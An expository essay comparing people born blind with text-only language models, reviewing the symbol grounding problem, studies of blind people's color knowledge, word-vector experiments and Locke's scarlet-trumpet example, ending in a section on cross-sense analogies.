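# Blindness as a comparison for text-only language models: one missing sense versus no senses and no bodily feeling

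## What grounding means and how the comparison with blindness is made

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which piece of text comes next. These programs write fluently about sunsets, toothache and the smell of bread, though the early ones were trained only on text. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how much a program can understand from text alone, and they often compare it to a person blind from birth. People born blind know a great deal about colors, much of it from conversation and reading, so perhaps a program can learn about red in the same way if it is trained on enough text. Critics of the comparison reply that a blind person can hear, touch and walk around, and has a body that feels hunger and fear, while the program has only text.

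### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem behind this dispute. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese using nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one string of characters with other strings, so looking them up only ever leads to more characters.

Harnad gives the story in two versions. In the first, the learner already speaks another language, and the task is very hard but possible. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, but they can draw on a first language, experience of the world, and guesses about what an ancient people probably wrote down. In the second, the learner has no language and must learn Chinese as a first one, which Harnad thinks is impossible. He adds in a footnote that it would still be impossible if the learner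 had the whole of Chinese literature instead of a dictionary. The footnote is the part most relevant to language models, because their training data is much more like a literature than a dictionary.

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can have meaning within a system itself when the system can explain them only with other symbols. The words in a book are about things only because readers already know what the words stand for. Harnad wanted to know what readers have that the book lacks.

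His own answer starts from the senses. A learner who sees many horses, and finds out from the consequences when she has named one correctly, learns to pick out the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" then attaches to whatever has those features. Direct grounding is this link between a word and the thing it names, formed by sensing or acting on that thing. If the learner has grounded "stripes" in the same way, and somebody tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she can recognize a zebra the first time she meets one. Her word "zebra" has borrowed grounding, a link formed through other words or experiences that are directly grounded. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, calls this indirect grounding, and holds that a language model's words cannot have even this, because none of them is directly grounded.

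Harnad was originally criticizing an older kind of AI, in which programmers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. A language model instead represents each word or word fragment as a vector, a long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the vectors carry information about how words relate, unlike the arbitrary symbols in older programs. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a version of Harnad's problem still arises. The vectors for "crimson" and "scarlet" may be close together because people use the two words in similar ways, but this closeness does not by itself connect either word to a color.

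Direct grounding can draw on more than the five familiar senses. A channel here means any one source of non-verbal information about the world or the body. Sight, hearing and touch are channels, and so is interoception, the sensing of internal bodily states such as heartbeat, breath, hunger, nausea and warmth. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, also counts the bodily senses as senses, and Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, use human ratings of words on six senses, including interoception.

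A text-only model is a language model trained only on text, without images, sound, touch, movement or bodily signals. A multimodal model also learns from images, sound or other non-text data. Chalmers points out that a text-only model's input would itself count as a sense if "sense" were defined loosely enough. The input is not a channel as defined here, because it is already verbal. The model receives text as discrete units, without the tone of a voice or the typeface of a printed page.

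### The argument from blindness

Writers who appeal to blindness seldom spell out the inference. Set out in full, it runs like this:

1. People born blind lack sight.
2. They nevertheless have rich knowledge of color.
3. So lacking a channel does not bar a mind from knowing about the domain of that channel.
4. A text-only model lacks channels.
5. So its lack does not bar it from knowing about the domains of those channels.

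The support for the second line begins with blind children, who use color words and verbs such as "look" and "see" appropriately from an early age, and whose grammar develops on the same timetable as that of sighted children, according to research reviewed in *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026). Their development varies and they have some narrow deficits, so "rich" does not mean complete, but few people on either side contest the line.

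The problem is in the step from the third line to the fifth. Blindness is the loss of one channel, but the fourth line, stated fully, is that a text-only model lacks every channel. Even if a mind could lack any one channel and still know about its domain, it would not follow that a mind could lack all of them at once and still know about all their domains. Similarly, a committee that needs half its members for a vote can still hold one if any single member is absent, but not if they all are. The evidence also doesn't cover each channel, since it concerns color, which is the domain of sight alone.

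Whether the step from blind people to text-only models can still be made depends on how blind people acquired their knowledge. Language may have supplied nearly all of it, and would have done so even for a listener with no other senses. In that case, a text-only model, which receives far more language, loses little by lacking those senses. Alternatively, language may have worked because blind people could connect its words to experience. They have felt warmth and weight and heard loud sounds, so when a sighted friend calls a color warm, heavy or loud, they can relate the description to something they know. If so, a text-only model lacks the experience that made the description useful.

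The pattern of blind children's deficits gives some support to the second possibility. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* locates the deficits in the few areas where no other sense can substitute for sight, and concludes that grounding need not be visual. That does not imply that grounding is unnecessary. A text-only model has no senses at all, so if this explanation is right, the deficits that are confined to a few areas in blind children would be general in the model. The inference is not conclusive, because a model is trained on far more language than any child hears, and the quantity might make up for some of the loss.

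### Knowledge, reference and grasp

This argument is about knowledge. People also use the comparison to argue that a model's words refer to things, or that the model understands what the words describe, and these conclusions need different evidence.

Knowledge here means giving right answers and drawing right inferences. Someone who knows about red can say that crimson is closer to pink than to turquoise and that a ripe tomato is red while an unripe one is not. Someone who knows about dread can say that it concerns the future and that a person who feels it sleeps badly. A questioner can test all of this without resolving any question about inner experience. In *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, slides for a debate at New York University, Chalmers (2023) proposed the term "b-understanding" for behaving as if one understands, and distinguished it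 from "e-understanding", the experience of understanding. Blindness is most informative about knowledge, because researchers collect answers and similarity judgments from blind participants.

A word's reference is what the word is about, and speakers can refer to things they know very little about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam observed that a speaker who cannot tell an elm from a beech still means elms by "elm", because the language community includes people who can. Using a word with the meaning one's community gives it, without fully mastering it, is called deference. Chalmers thinks a system whose only input is language could refer in a similar way. From sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii", it could come to have thoughts about Obama, much as newspaper readers who have never met him do, because the use of the name traces back through the community to the man.

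Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They distinguish five kinds of grounding (referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic) and argue that the dictionary problem concerns only the referential kind. In their view, some text-only models can have referential grounding, and neither a body nor training on images is necessary or sufficient for it. They say they are not claiming that such models understand anything.

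Hardly anyone doubts that a blind speaker's word "red" refers to red. But her case is imperfect evidence about text-only models, because she defers to other speakers about the word as a member of their community, and she has grounded thousands of other words for herself. Harnad and Chalmers disagree about whether a program that has grounded no words can defer at all.

Grasp, or feeling, is what somebody lacks when they give the right answers and refer to the right things but don't know what red looks like or what dread feels like. The usual illustration is Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Chalmers holds that a being with language and no senses would be in Mary's position. It could talk knowledgeably about red, but its understanding would be incomplete and would rest on deferring to others or on knowing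 how the colors relate to one another. He expects something similar for loudness, pain and the movements of the body.

The comparison with blindness counts against the claim that a language model can grasp an experience from words alone. A person born blind may know more about color than many sighted people, but that knowledge does not give her the experience of seeing it. If words do not produce the experience in a person with a working brain and several other senses, her case gives no reason to think they produce it in a program. The comparison is even less useful for dread, because blind people feel dread in their own chests and stomachs and so are not examples of people who know it only from description.

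This does not prove that models lack experience. Chalmers tentatively leans toward the view that a text-only model might have something like sensory representations or experiences if it received images translated into text, because it would process them much as a multimodal model processes pictures. Harnad denies that language models understand, but he does not think adding senses would settle whether they feel. He writes that even if a robot could do everything a person can do, nobody could explain how or why it felt anything.

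### Who uses the comparison and who warns against it

The comparison is soundest when it answers a universal claim. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) found that the way text-trained models arrange color words partly matches the way people perceive colors. They close by citing evidence that people born blind understand both the similarities among colors and the colors of objects. They use it to counter the empiricist view, which they trace to John Locke and David Hume, that one can learn about what the senses reveal only through direct experience. Because that view is universal, one counterexample is enough to refute it. This removes an objection to the idea that text-only models could know something about color, but evidence that they do has to come from the models.

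Abdou and colleagues also list the philosopher Frank Jackson, who invented Mary, as a recent holder of the empiricist view, but his example fits that view poorly. Mary has all the knowledge of color that anyone could put into words. She lacks the experience of seeing color, and no finding about what blind people know bears on that.

Xu and colleagues describe, but do not endorse, a stronger use of the comparison. On this view, language can substitute for a body in a model, much as it gives blind people knowledge of color. They argue that blind people can also draw on touch and internal sensations, which are correlated with visual knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much of what blind people know came from language. In their own measurements, models fell further short of human ratings on the senses and movement than in other areas.

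Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare a model that learns from text to a person born blind who learns from language what animals look like. They argue that text contains words and the relations among them, so a model can learn from it which things are similar. Perceptual content, they say, has to come from the senses, and a model without senses can only infer it from neighboring words. They add that color is the part of animal appearance that blind people learn least well.

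In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on words and questions about the senses and found that training on images brought little or no advantage. They cite blind people's knowledge of shape, texture and size as a sign of how much language can convey, but caution that blind people, unlike language models, have touch and hearing. *The Missing Root* (2026), by contrast, takes blind people's command of space as a sign that the human grasp of geometry is fundamentally tactile. It likens a text-only model to a mind in a dark room that receives telegraph messages about a world it has never touched. On this reading, blind people succeed because they have a sense that the model lacks. Even Helen Keller, who was deaf as well as blind, was far from the model's position because, as Chalmers notes, she kept touch, smell,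 taste and the bodily senses.

### Why the text-only model is still the test case

Text-only language models are no longer typical, since leading models now take in images as well. Of the models that Xu and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from language alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. Text-only models are still the clearer case for the argument from blindness, because anything they get right about color came from words, whereas a multimodal model may have learned the same answer from images.

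Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some non-verbal knowledge may reach a text-only model through human feedback. Developers commonly have people judge a model's answers and then train the model further on those judgments, and those people have eyes and bodies. Xu and colleagues do not think that this changes their main findings.

Training a model on pictures as well as text also does not simply repair the comparison. The model gains something like the one channel a blind person lacks, but it still has no touch, movement or interoception, which the blind person has always had.

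## Learning about color from language and from reasoning about causes

A blind person's other senses give little obvious help with color, since nobody can touch or hear the yellow of a banana. People can still learn about color in at least two ways that don't rely on a substitute sense. They can notice which words others use alongside color names, and they can infer a thing's likely color from what it is and what it is for. If something with no senses at all could do both, the argument from blindness would also apply to text-only models, at least for knowledge of color.

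### How word patterns yield similarities

Word patterns are the statistics of which words occur near which others. Suppose somebody counts how often three color words occur close to four other words in a small collection of text. These counts are invented:

| | warm | fire | sky | cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| orange | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| blue | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

Each row is a vector, like a language model's vector for a word but much shorter. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Counts are never negative, so the cosine lies between 0, for words that share no contexts, and 1, for words whose counts are in the same proportions.

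For red and orange, the products add up to 42 + 48 + 2 + 1 = 93. The lengths are √102 ≈ 10.10 and √90 ≈ 9.49, so the cosine is about 0.97. For red and blue, the products add up to 6 + 8 + 8 + 7 = 29 and the lengths are about 10.10 and 10.72, so the cosine is about 0.27. A program that does this arithmetic puts red close to orange and far from blue without ever having received any light.

The program can find that "red" and "orange" are similar even if they never occur in the same sentence, because it compares the other words they occur with. It doesn't use the meanings of those other words, so replacing "warm", "fire", "sky" and "cold" with four nonsense words would leave the cosines unchanged. A blind reader has felt warmth and stood near a fire, but the program gets the similarities right without that experience.

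Real systems use far more contexts, and many learn their vectors by predicting words instead of counting them. In *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024) used vectors of 300 numbers that a program had learned from about 11 billion words of Italian by predicting each word from the words around it. They point out that such programs have no separate mechanism for logical inference, although their vectors can still contain knowledge that a person would reach by inference.

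### What people born blind know about color similarity

People born blind know which colors are alike. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues cite Marmor (1978), Shepard and Cooper (1992), and Saysani and colleagues (2018, 2021) as evidence that blind and sighted adults share this knowledge. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) summarize the main pattern in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*: blind adults know that red and orange resemble each other and differ from blue and green. The invented counts above produce the same pattern.

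*Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (Toro-Hernández, Lagos and Chaigneau, 2026) reports, however, that in Saysani and colleagues' 2021 work, sighted participants categorized colors fairly consistently while blind participants varied much more. The variation seemed to follow differences in their linguistic experience with color terms. This is some evidence that blind people's knowledge of color comes from language, since we would then expect people exposed to different language to differ in what they learned.

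People can also know an object's color without using it to judge how similar the object is to others. Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007) asked blind and sighted people how similar everyday things were. The two groups' answers correlated strongly (above .88), but for foods and vegetables, color influenced only the sighted people's judgments. Kim and colleagues note that color didn't influence the judgments even of blind participants who could correctly say that bananas are yellow.

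Brain imaging also shows both overlap and difference between blind and sighted people. According to Toro-Hernández and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that language about color activated some of the same brain regions in both groups, and other regions only in sighted people. Bottini and colleagues (2020) found that sighted people relied more on visual brain areas when judging colors, although the two groups performed comparably. The shared regions suggest that sighted people, too, hold some of their color knowledge in a form that does not depend on sight. That form may still depend on other senses, because everyone in these studies could hear and touch.

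Blind people also seem to treat visual words differently from abstract ones. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that blind adults' brains respond in three different ways to "rainbow", which blind people cannot perceive, "freedom", which nobody can perceive, and "rain", which blind people can hear and feel.

### Recovering color similarity from text

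Tests of text-only models can isolate what word patterns contribute to knowledge of color, which studies of blind people cannot do. Abdou and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which are small and old by today's standards.

The researchers used a color space called CIELAB as their standard of comparison. It gives every color three coordinates: its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. Distances in the space correspond to how different two colors look. An existing survey had asked 51 English speakers to name 330 color samples, and the researchers used the answers to calculate an average position for each color word. For every pair among the 18 most common color words, they calculated one similarity from the positions and another from a model's vectors. They then measured how closely the two sets of similarities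 agreed in rank order, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

The agreement was real but modest. BERT reached at most .26 and ELECTRA .25 when the researchers drew the vectors from ordinary sentences containing the color words. When they shuffled the color positions at random, the agreement disappeared. Counts of which words occurred within three places of each color word reached .17, so a program hardly more complicated than the worked example above can recover part of the pattern.

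Abdou and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts a model's vectors into color coordinates. It accounted for more of the variation in the coordinates than the same formula fitted to scrambled colors, and the difference was roughly three quarters of the total variation. This figure is more impressive than the one from the comparison of similarities, but it comes from an easier test, because the researchers supplied examples of which word went with which color. The comparison of similarities used no such examples.

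Warm colors matched the color space better than cool ones. The match was also better for color words that people often use as ordinary adjectives, and worse for those that tend to occur in fixed combinations with particular words, as "blue" does in "once in a blue moon". What a model can recover about a color therefore depends partly on how people use its name, which has little to do with how the color looks.

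The same kind of learning may explain why blind people associate colors with adjectives, such as red with hot, much as sighted people do. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, observe that some of these associations have an obvious origin in sight, such as the red glow of embers, yet many people born blind share them. Van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, propose more generally that people who cannot observe what a word refers to can still align their understanding of it with their community's by noticing the contexts in which others use it. Campbell and colleagues report that the contexts of color words predicted both blind and sighted people's ratings.

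Word patterns are less reliable for the colors of particular objects. Hauptman and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' finding that modern language models usually name the same colors for objects as sighted people do, but smaller models sometimes do not. Some call bananas green, apparently because writers mention a banana's color more often when it is unusual. Hauptman and colleagues add that blind people do not seem to make this mistake.

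### Sorting animals by their appearance

Kim and colleagues tested how blind people learn what particular things look like. They asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by color. For every pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people put both in the same pile. They then compared blind people's results with sighted people's.

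The researchers were testing two explanations of how blind people learn what animals look like. If blind people mainly remember descriptions such as "elephants are gray", they should agree with sighted people most about the features that are easiest to describe. If they infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, they should agree most about features typical of that kind. For example, somebody who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that its breast is red.

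The researchers measured how easy each property was to describe by the chance that two descriptions drawn at random from sighted people's answers would use the same word. For example, if eight of ten people called an animal gray and two called it brown, the chance would be (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about .64.

| | Shape | Skin texture | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between blind and sighted people | .81 | .77 | .35 |
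| How uniformly sighted people described it | .11 | .17 | .47 |
| Match with evolutionary relatedness, sighted people | .45 | .48 | .03 |
| Match with evolutionary relatedness, blind people | .50 | .56 | .21 |

Color was the easiest property to put into words, but it was the one on which blind and sighted people agreed least. Sighted people made piles of white animals, such as polar bears, sheep and swans, and of pink ones, such as pigs and flamingos. Blind people made no such groups. Their color piles weakly matched the animals' evolutionary relationships, while sighted people's did not, so some blind participants may have relied on the kind of animal even where it was a poor guide to color.

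Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people learn about animals' appearance mainly by inference rather than by memorizing descriptions. Consistent with this, blind participants tended to treat bats as having the skin of mammals but the shape of birds. They also missed distinctions that cut across broad kinds of animals, and only sighted participants grouped hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs together as having similar skin.

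Touch could explain part of the same result, since color is the only one of the three properties that cannot be felt. A blind person may well have felt fur, feathers and bare skin, and handled small animals or toy ones. Most people know a giraffe or a killer whale chiefly by sight, as Kim and colleagues point out, so few participants can have learned its shape by hand. But someone who infers that a crow has feathers may still be drawing on having held a feather. The experiment does not separate the contributions of inference and touch.

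### What sighted people leave unsaid

Two letters to the journal objected to the conclusion about descriptions. In one, *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan tested word vectors learned from text on similar tasks. To find out what covers a shark's body, for instance, they checked whether the vector for "shark" was closer to the one for "skin" or the one for "feathers". Similarities among the vectors correlated with how people had sorted the animals.

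The vectors contained much less information about the animals' colors than about their shapes. Learning from word patterns would therefore produce the same poor performance on color that blind people show, which Kim and colleagues had taken as evidence against learning from descriptions. The color information that the vectors did contain predicted how blind people sorted the animals but, as Anceresi and colleagues note, not how sighted people did. The vectors also reflected which animals belong to which families, so the knowledge of kinds that blind people reason from could itself come from text.

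Lewis and colleagues found a similar correspondence for words such as "twinkle", "flare" and "sparkle". Blind people's similarity judgments for these words correlated at .90 with sighted people's. Similarities between the word vectors correlated at .63 with blind people's judgments and .59 with sighted people's. Bao and Hasson (2024), in *Identifying and Interpreting Non-Aligned Human Conceptual Representations Using Language Modeling*, used different vectors and also predicted judgments of verbs for giving off light moderately well, at .56 for blind people and .42 for sighted people. For verbs of touching, such as "pat" and "rub", the figures were only .16 and .14. The touch figures rose to about .4 when they used only the most useful of the 300 numbers in each vector, so text contains some of the relevant information, but a simple cosine doesn't capture much of it.

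The other letter explained why descriptions might be a poor source of information about color in particular. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for colors that speakers attributed to the 30 animals. For 23 of the animals, the color that speakers mentioned most often was not the typical one, as in "white elephant". Only a quarter of all mentions gave the animal's typical color. People seldom state what their listeners already know, such as that a ball is round.

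This undermines a step in Kim and colleagues' argument. They measured how closely sighted people agree when asked to describe a color, not how often they mention it in conversation. A blind listener who relied entirely on descriptions would do badly on animal colors if the descriptions were rare and misleading. Ostarek and colleagues also argue that the inference explanation is circular, because people probably learn much of what they know about kinds of animals from language. They think learning from descriptions and learning by inference depend on each other.

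The two letters are compatible. Lewis and colleagues show that text contains a good deal of information about appearance, and Ostarek and colleagues show that typical animal colors are an exception. Both groups were criticizing Kim and colleagues, who replied to each. In *Reply to Lewis et al*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) say they had not meant to reject language as a source of visual knowledge, and hold that inference is essential to learning about appearance from language. In their reply to Ostarek and colleagues, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) argue that human learning from language is very different from tracking which words occur together. By then both sides accepted that language was an important source, but they still disagreed about how people use it.

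Anceresi and colleagues later found some evidence that blind people are especially sensitive to word patterns. They reanalyzed an experiment with 21 people who had lost their sight before age three and 21 sighted people. Participants heard real and invented Italian adjectives and decided as fast as they could which were real. Both groups recognized a word faster when its vector had close neighbors, and the effect was stronger among the blind participants. However, the difference between the groups barely reached statistical significance, and recognizing a word requires much less than knowing what color something is.

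### Disagreeing about bananas and agreeing about why

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and two co-authors distinguished knowing an object's color from understanding why it has one. Emma Barratt reports in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest* that they tested 20 blind and 19 sighted people on 54 objects. Hauptman and colleagues report that all of the sighted participants called bananas yellow, but only half of the blind participants did.

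The researchers then asked how likely it was that two objects of the same kind, picked at random, would have the same color. Both groups gave high ratings to natural things such as lemons and to artifacts whose color matters to their function, such as stop signs, but low ratings to artifacts such as cars, whose color matters little to their function. A blind person could be wrong about the color of a lemon and still know that another lemon would probably be the same color.

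A control question ruled out the possibility that participants simply thought of natural things as more uniform. When asked whether two people would do the same thing with an object, both groups reversed their answers, saying that people do mostly the same thing with a car but many different things with a leaf. Blind participants did, however, draw a somewhat weaker contrast than sighted ones between the colors of natural things and those of ordinary artifacts.

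That difference disappeared when the objects were imaginary. The researchers told participants about an explorer on a remote island and objects found only there. Participants could not have seen these objects or heard their colors mentioned, so they had to reason from what kind of thing each one was. Blind and sighted people again gave similar ratings, which is strong evidence that both groups inferred their answers.

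The participants' explanations also showed reasoning about causes. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) reports that one blind person thought polar bears were black and explained that this would help them absorb heat and stay warm. The answer is wrong, but it is a sensible inference from what the person knew about heat and about cold places. A sighted person who says polar bears are white may only be remembering a picture.

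Blind people in the experiments often did not know what color particular things are, but their understanding of why things have the colors they do was close to that of sighted people. In the National Eye Institute's summary (2021), Marina Bedny, the senior author, contrasts these findings with an intuition going back to Locke that a blind person could memorize that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of color.

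### Estimating how many colors an object has

Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and a language model to estimate how many colors various artifacts were likely to have. The artifacts formed 30 pairs of similarly shaped objects. In each pair, having many colors helped one object do its job but was irrelevant or a hindrance for the other. One pair was a fairy tale book and an instructional manual, and another was fruit candies and mild painkillers.

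The researchers expected blind people to reason from the maker's purpose. For example, a fairy tale book has to attract children, and candy colors often indicate flavor. To check this, they asked 20 other sighted people how much having many colors would help each object's function. These ratings predicted the number of colors almost equally well for both groups, with correlations of .82 for blind participants and .84 for sighted ones. Both groups named brighter colors such as red and blue more often for objects that benefit from being colorful, and neutral colors such as black and white more often for the others.

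Participants' explanations differed more. One sighted person said of fairy tale books, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind person said that such books are for children and that colors catch a child's attention. Sighted people could remember how particular books looked, while blind people had to reason from what the books are for.

The researchers asked GPT-4 the same questions. They compared the answers across all 60 objects, and they also compared the differences between the answers for the two objects in each pair. For example, if someone guesses nine colors for the fairy tale book and two for the manual, the difference is seven. The second measure is more demanding because knowing how colorful books usually are does not help when both objects are books.

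| Comparison | All objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted with sighted | .72 | .86 |
| Blind with sighted | .59 | .51 |
| Blind with GPT-4 | .50 | .60 |
| Sighted with GPT-4 | .50 | .23, not significant |

These rank correlations measure how similarly two sets of answers order the objects, regardless of the exact numbers. The first column averages the correlations of individual participants, while the second compares group averages, so figures in different columns are not directly comparable.

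Across all objects, people agreed with one another more than with GPT-4. Part of that gap may come from the method, because the researchers compared each person with the average of 40 sighted people and with a single model, and an average over many people is steadier than one set of answers. But some of GPT-4's answers were unlike anyone's. The number of colors it gave for scrapbooking tape was far above its own average, while the number blind participants gave was only slightly above theirs and the number sighted participants gave was somewhat below theirs.

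GPT-4's answers about the differences within pairs correlated with blind people's answers, but not reliably with sighted people's. One would expect this if blind people and the model both relied on language while sighted people also used visual memories. With only 30 pairs, though, a correlation of .23 does not rule out a moderate relation to sighted people's answers. Similar answers also don't show that the model reached them in the same way as blind people. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colorfulness from language in partly different ways.

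The model's explanations do not establish how it reached its answers. Its explanation for the instructional manual began "Most I've seen usually have a base color". This reads like the answer of a sighted person who remembers manuals, and the model presumably produced it because people write that way. A blind participant's explanation is better evidence of how they reached their answers, because it is consistent with both the estimates and what a person without sight could have known.

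GPT-4 also may not belong in this comparison. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 among the models that also learned from images. A version that accepts only text could still have been trained on images. If it was, its success does not show that language alone is enough.

### What word patterns and causal reasoning require

Learning from word patterns requires no senses, as the worked example shows, but it does require text, and programs use a great deal of it. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day would need about a hundred years to hear as many words as there are in the subtitles that Ostarek and colleagues searched, and about 1,500 years to hear the 11 billion used to build Anceresi and colleagues' vectors. When a program finds a similarity in that much text, it shows that the information is there, but not that a blind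 person could have found it in the same way.

If blind people learn about color from far less language than language models do, something else must be making their learning efficient. Hauptman and colleagues think it is causal reasoning, which saves people from remembering each fact separately. Experience through their other senses may also help.

Young children's vocabularies suggest that experience helps, at least early on. Campbell and colleagues compared 36 children born blind with 72 sighted children who had equally large vocabularies. According to their parents, the blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see". Blind children do learn these words, but they seem to find them harder to learn than words for things they can perceive. Campbell and colleagues also describe a hypothesis that knowing a small set of words helps a child learn more. If children learn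 those first words mostly through perception, then even a blind child's later learning from language builds on the senses.

It is harder to say whether causal reasoning depends on the senses. The person who thought that polar bears were black needed to know that the Arctic is cold, that dark things absorb heat and that animals must stay warm. A text-only model could learn all of this from reading. But the person had also been cold, had felt the sun on their skin, and knew from experience why an animal would want to be warm. The reasoning about fairy tale books also depends on knowing what it is to attract a child's attention, which people learn from living with others as well as from reading.

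One view is that causal knowledge is abstract enough to be learned from language, and that experience is incidental. Another is that people first learn about causes by pushing, handling, making and wanting things, and that language then extends this knowledge to cases they have not encountered. Studies of blind people cannot decide between these views, because all the participants have bodies and have acted on the world since infancy. Hauptman and colleagues hold that language shapes people's causal theories, but they leave open how people construct those theories from what they hear.

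Text-only models could help decide whether reasoning about the causes of color requires touch or action, since they have never handled anything. So far, their strengths look different from blind people's. Half of the blind participants did not call bananas yellow, but they reasoned well about why things have the colors they do. GPT-4 correctly gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, which are hard to infer, but misjudges scrapbooking tape. Hauptman and colleagues point out that a model with so much text and memory might imitate human inferences without making them. Newly invented objects would be a better test than familiar ones, because a model could not have taken its answers from descriptions of them. If a model that had learned only from text judged their colors as blind people do, that would be good evidence that such reasoning does not require touch or action.

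## Comparing color with sound, touch and temperature

Sighted people often explain colors to blind people by comparing them with heat, weight or sound. If a blind person's other senses help her understand color, they probably do so through such comparisons.

In the seventeenth century, John Locke made fun of a comparison between color and sound. *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* tells of a studious blind man who puzzled over the names of colors, with help from books and friends, until he boasted that he knew what scarlet was. When a friend asked him to explain, he said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

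### What Locke took the trumpet to show

Locke considers scarlet a simple idea, meaning one without parts. A definition explains a word through several other words, each standing for its own idea, and no combination of other ideas can produce an idea without parts. He also anticipates the problem with Harnad's Chinese dictionary, remarking that definitions cannot go on forever.

Words can convey complex ideas, however, if the listener already has the parts. Someone who has seen all the colors but never a rainbow could learn what one is from a description of its shape, size, position and order of colors. A blind man could not, but he could understand "statue" without an analogy, because he knows shape by touch, and hands and eyes can both detect it.

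Locke doesn't think science would help either. He imagines telling a blind man that light consists of tiny balls striking the back of the eye. The man might understand this perfectly and still have no idea of light, just as knowing the shape and motion of a sharp piece of steel doesn't give anyone the idea of pain.

Locke's one concession is that someone who has never eaten pineapple can get closer to its taste by hearing which familiar tastes it resembles, though what they imagine will still be very different from the real taste. He doesn't think this works between senses. He says that expecting sounds to convey colors would be like expecting to taste, smell and see with our ears.

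This argument makes a strong case that the blind man did not grasp what scarlet is, but it doesn't show that he had learned nothing about it. *Implicit associations between individual properties of color and sound* (Anikin and Johansson, 2018) found that people associate louder sounds with colors that stand out more. Scarlet stands out and trumpets are loud, so he may have learned something true about scarlet without learning how it looks.

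### What an analogy carries over

The psychologist Dedre Gentner developed structure-mapping theory, an influential account of analogy. Minervino, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind*, explain it with Virginia Woolf's image of a woman who let her life waste like a tap left running. The reader notices that water flows from the tap to the drain and that life flows from the present into the past. Because the two relations match, the reader pairs water with life, the tap with the present and the drain with the past. The reader then infers that the woman's life, like the water, flowed to no purpose, but does not transfer physical properties of water such as wetness.

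The same procedure can turn light and dark into loud and soft. In the CIELAB color space, lightness runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. Suppose a teacher converts it into sound by this invented rule:

loudness in decibels = 30 + lightness / 2

Lightness can be translated into loudness, with black as a whisper at 30 decibels and white as loud as a busy street, at 80. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, grays of 20, 50 and 80 then become sounds of 40, 55 and 70 decibels. A blind listener can learn the order of the grays and the size of the contrasts between them from these sounds. She can tell, for example, that the second gray lies halfway between the other two, and that black and white differ more than any two of the grays do. But she can't learn from the sounds what gray looks like.

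She also has to take the direction of the rule on trust. If the teacher had used 80 − lightness / 2, black would be loud and white soft, and the contrasts would be just as accurate. Sighted people don't find loudness the obvious choice either. In Anikin and Johansson's experiments, participants associated lightness specifically with pitch, matching higher sounds to lighter colors.

Hue is harder to convert because it has no lowest or highest value. On a painter's color wheel, the hues run from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. The table shows two ways of fitting this circle onto a scale. The first cuts the circle between purple and red and assigns the six hues to notes of rising pitch. The second treats orange as the warmest hue and blue as the coolest, with warmth decreasing smoothly from orange to blue in both directions around the circle.

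| Hue | Pitch (1 is lowest) | Warmth (1 is warmest, −1 coolest) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.5 |
| Orange | 2 | 1 |
| Yellow | 3 | 0.5 |
| Green | 4 | −0.5 |
| Blue | 5 | −1 |
| Purple | 6 | −0.5 |

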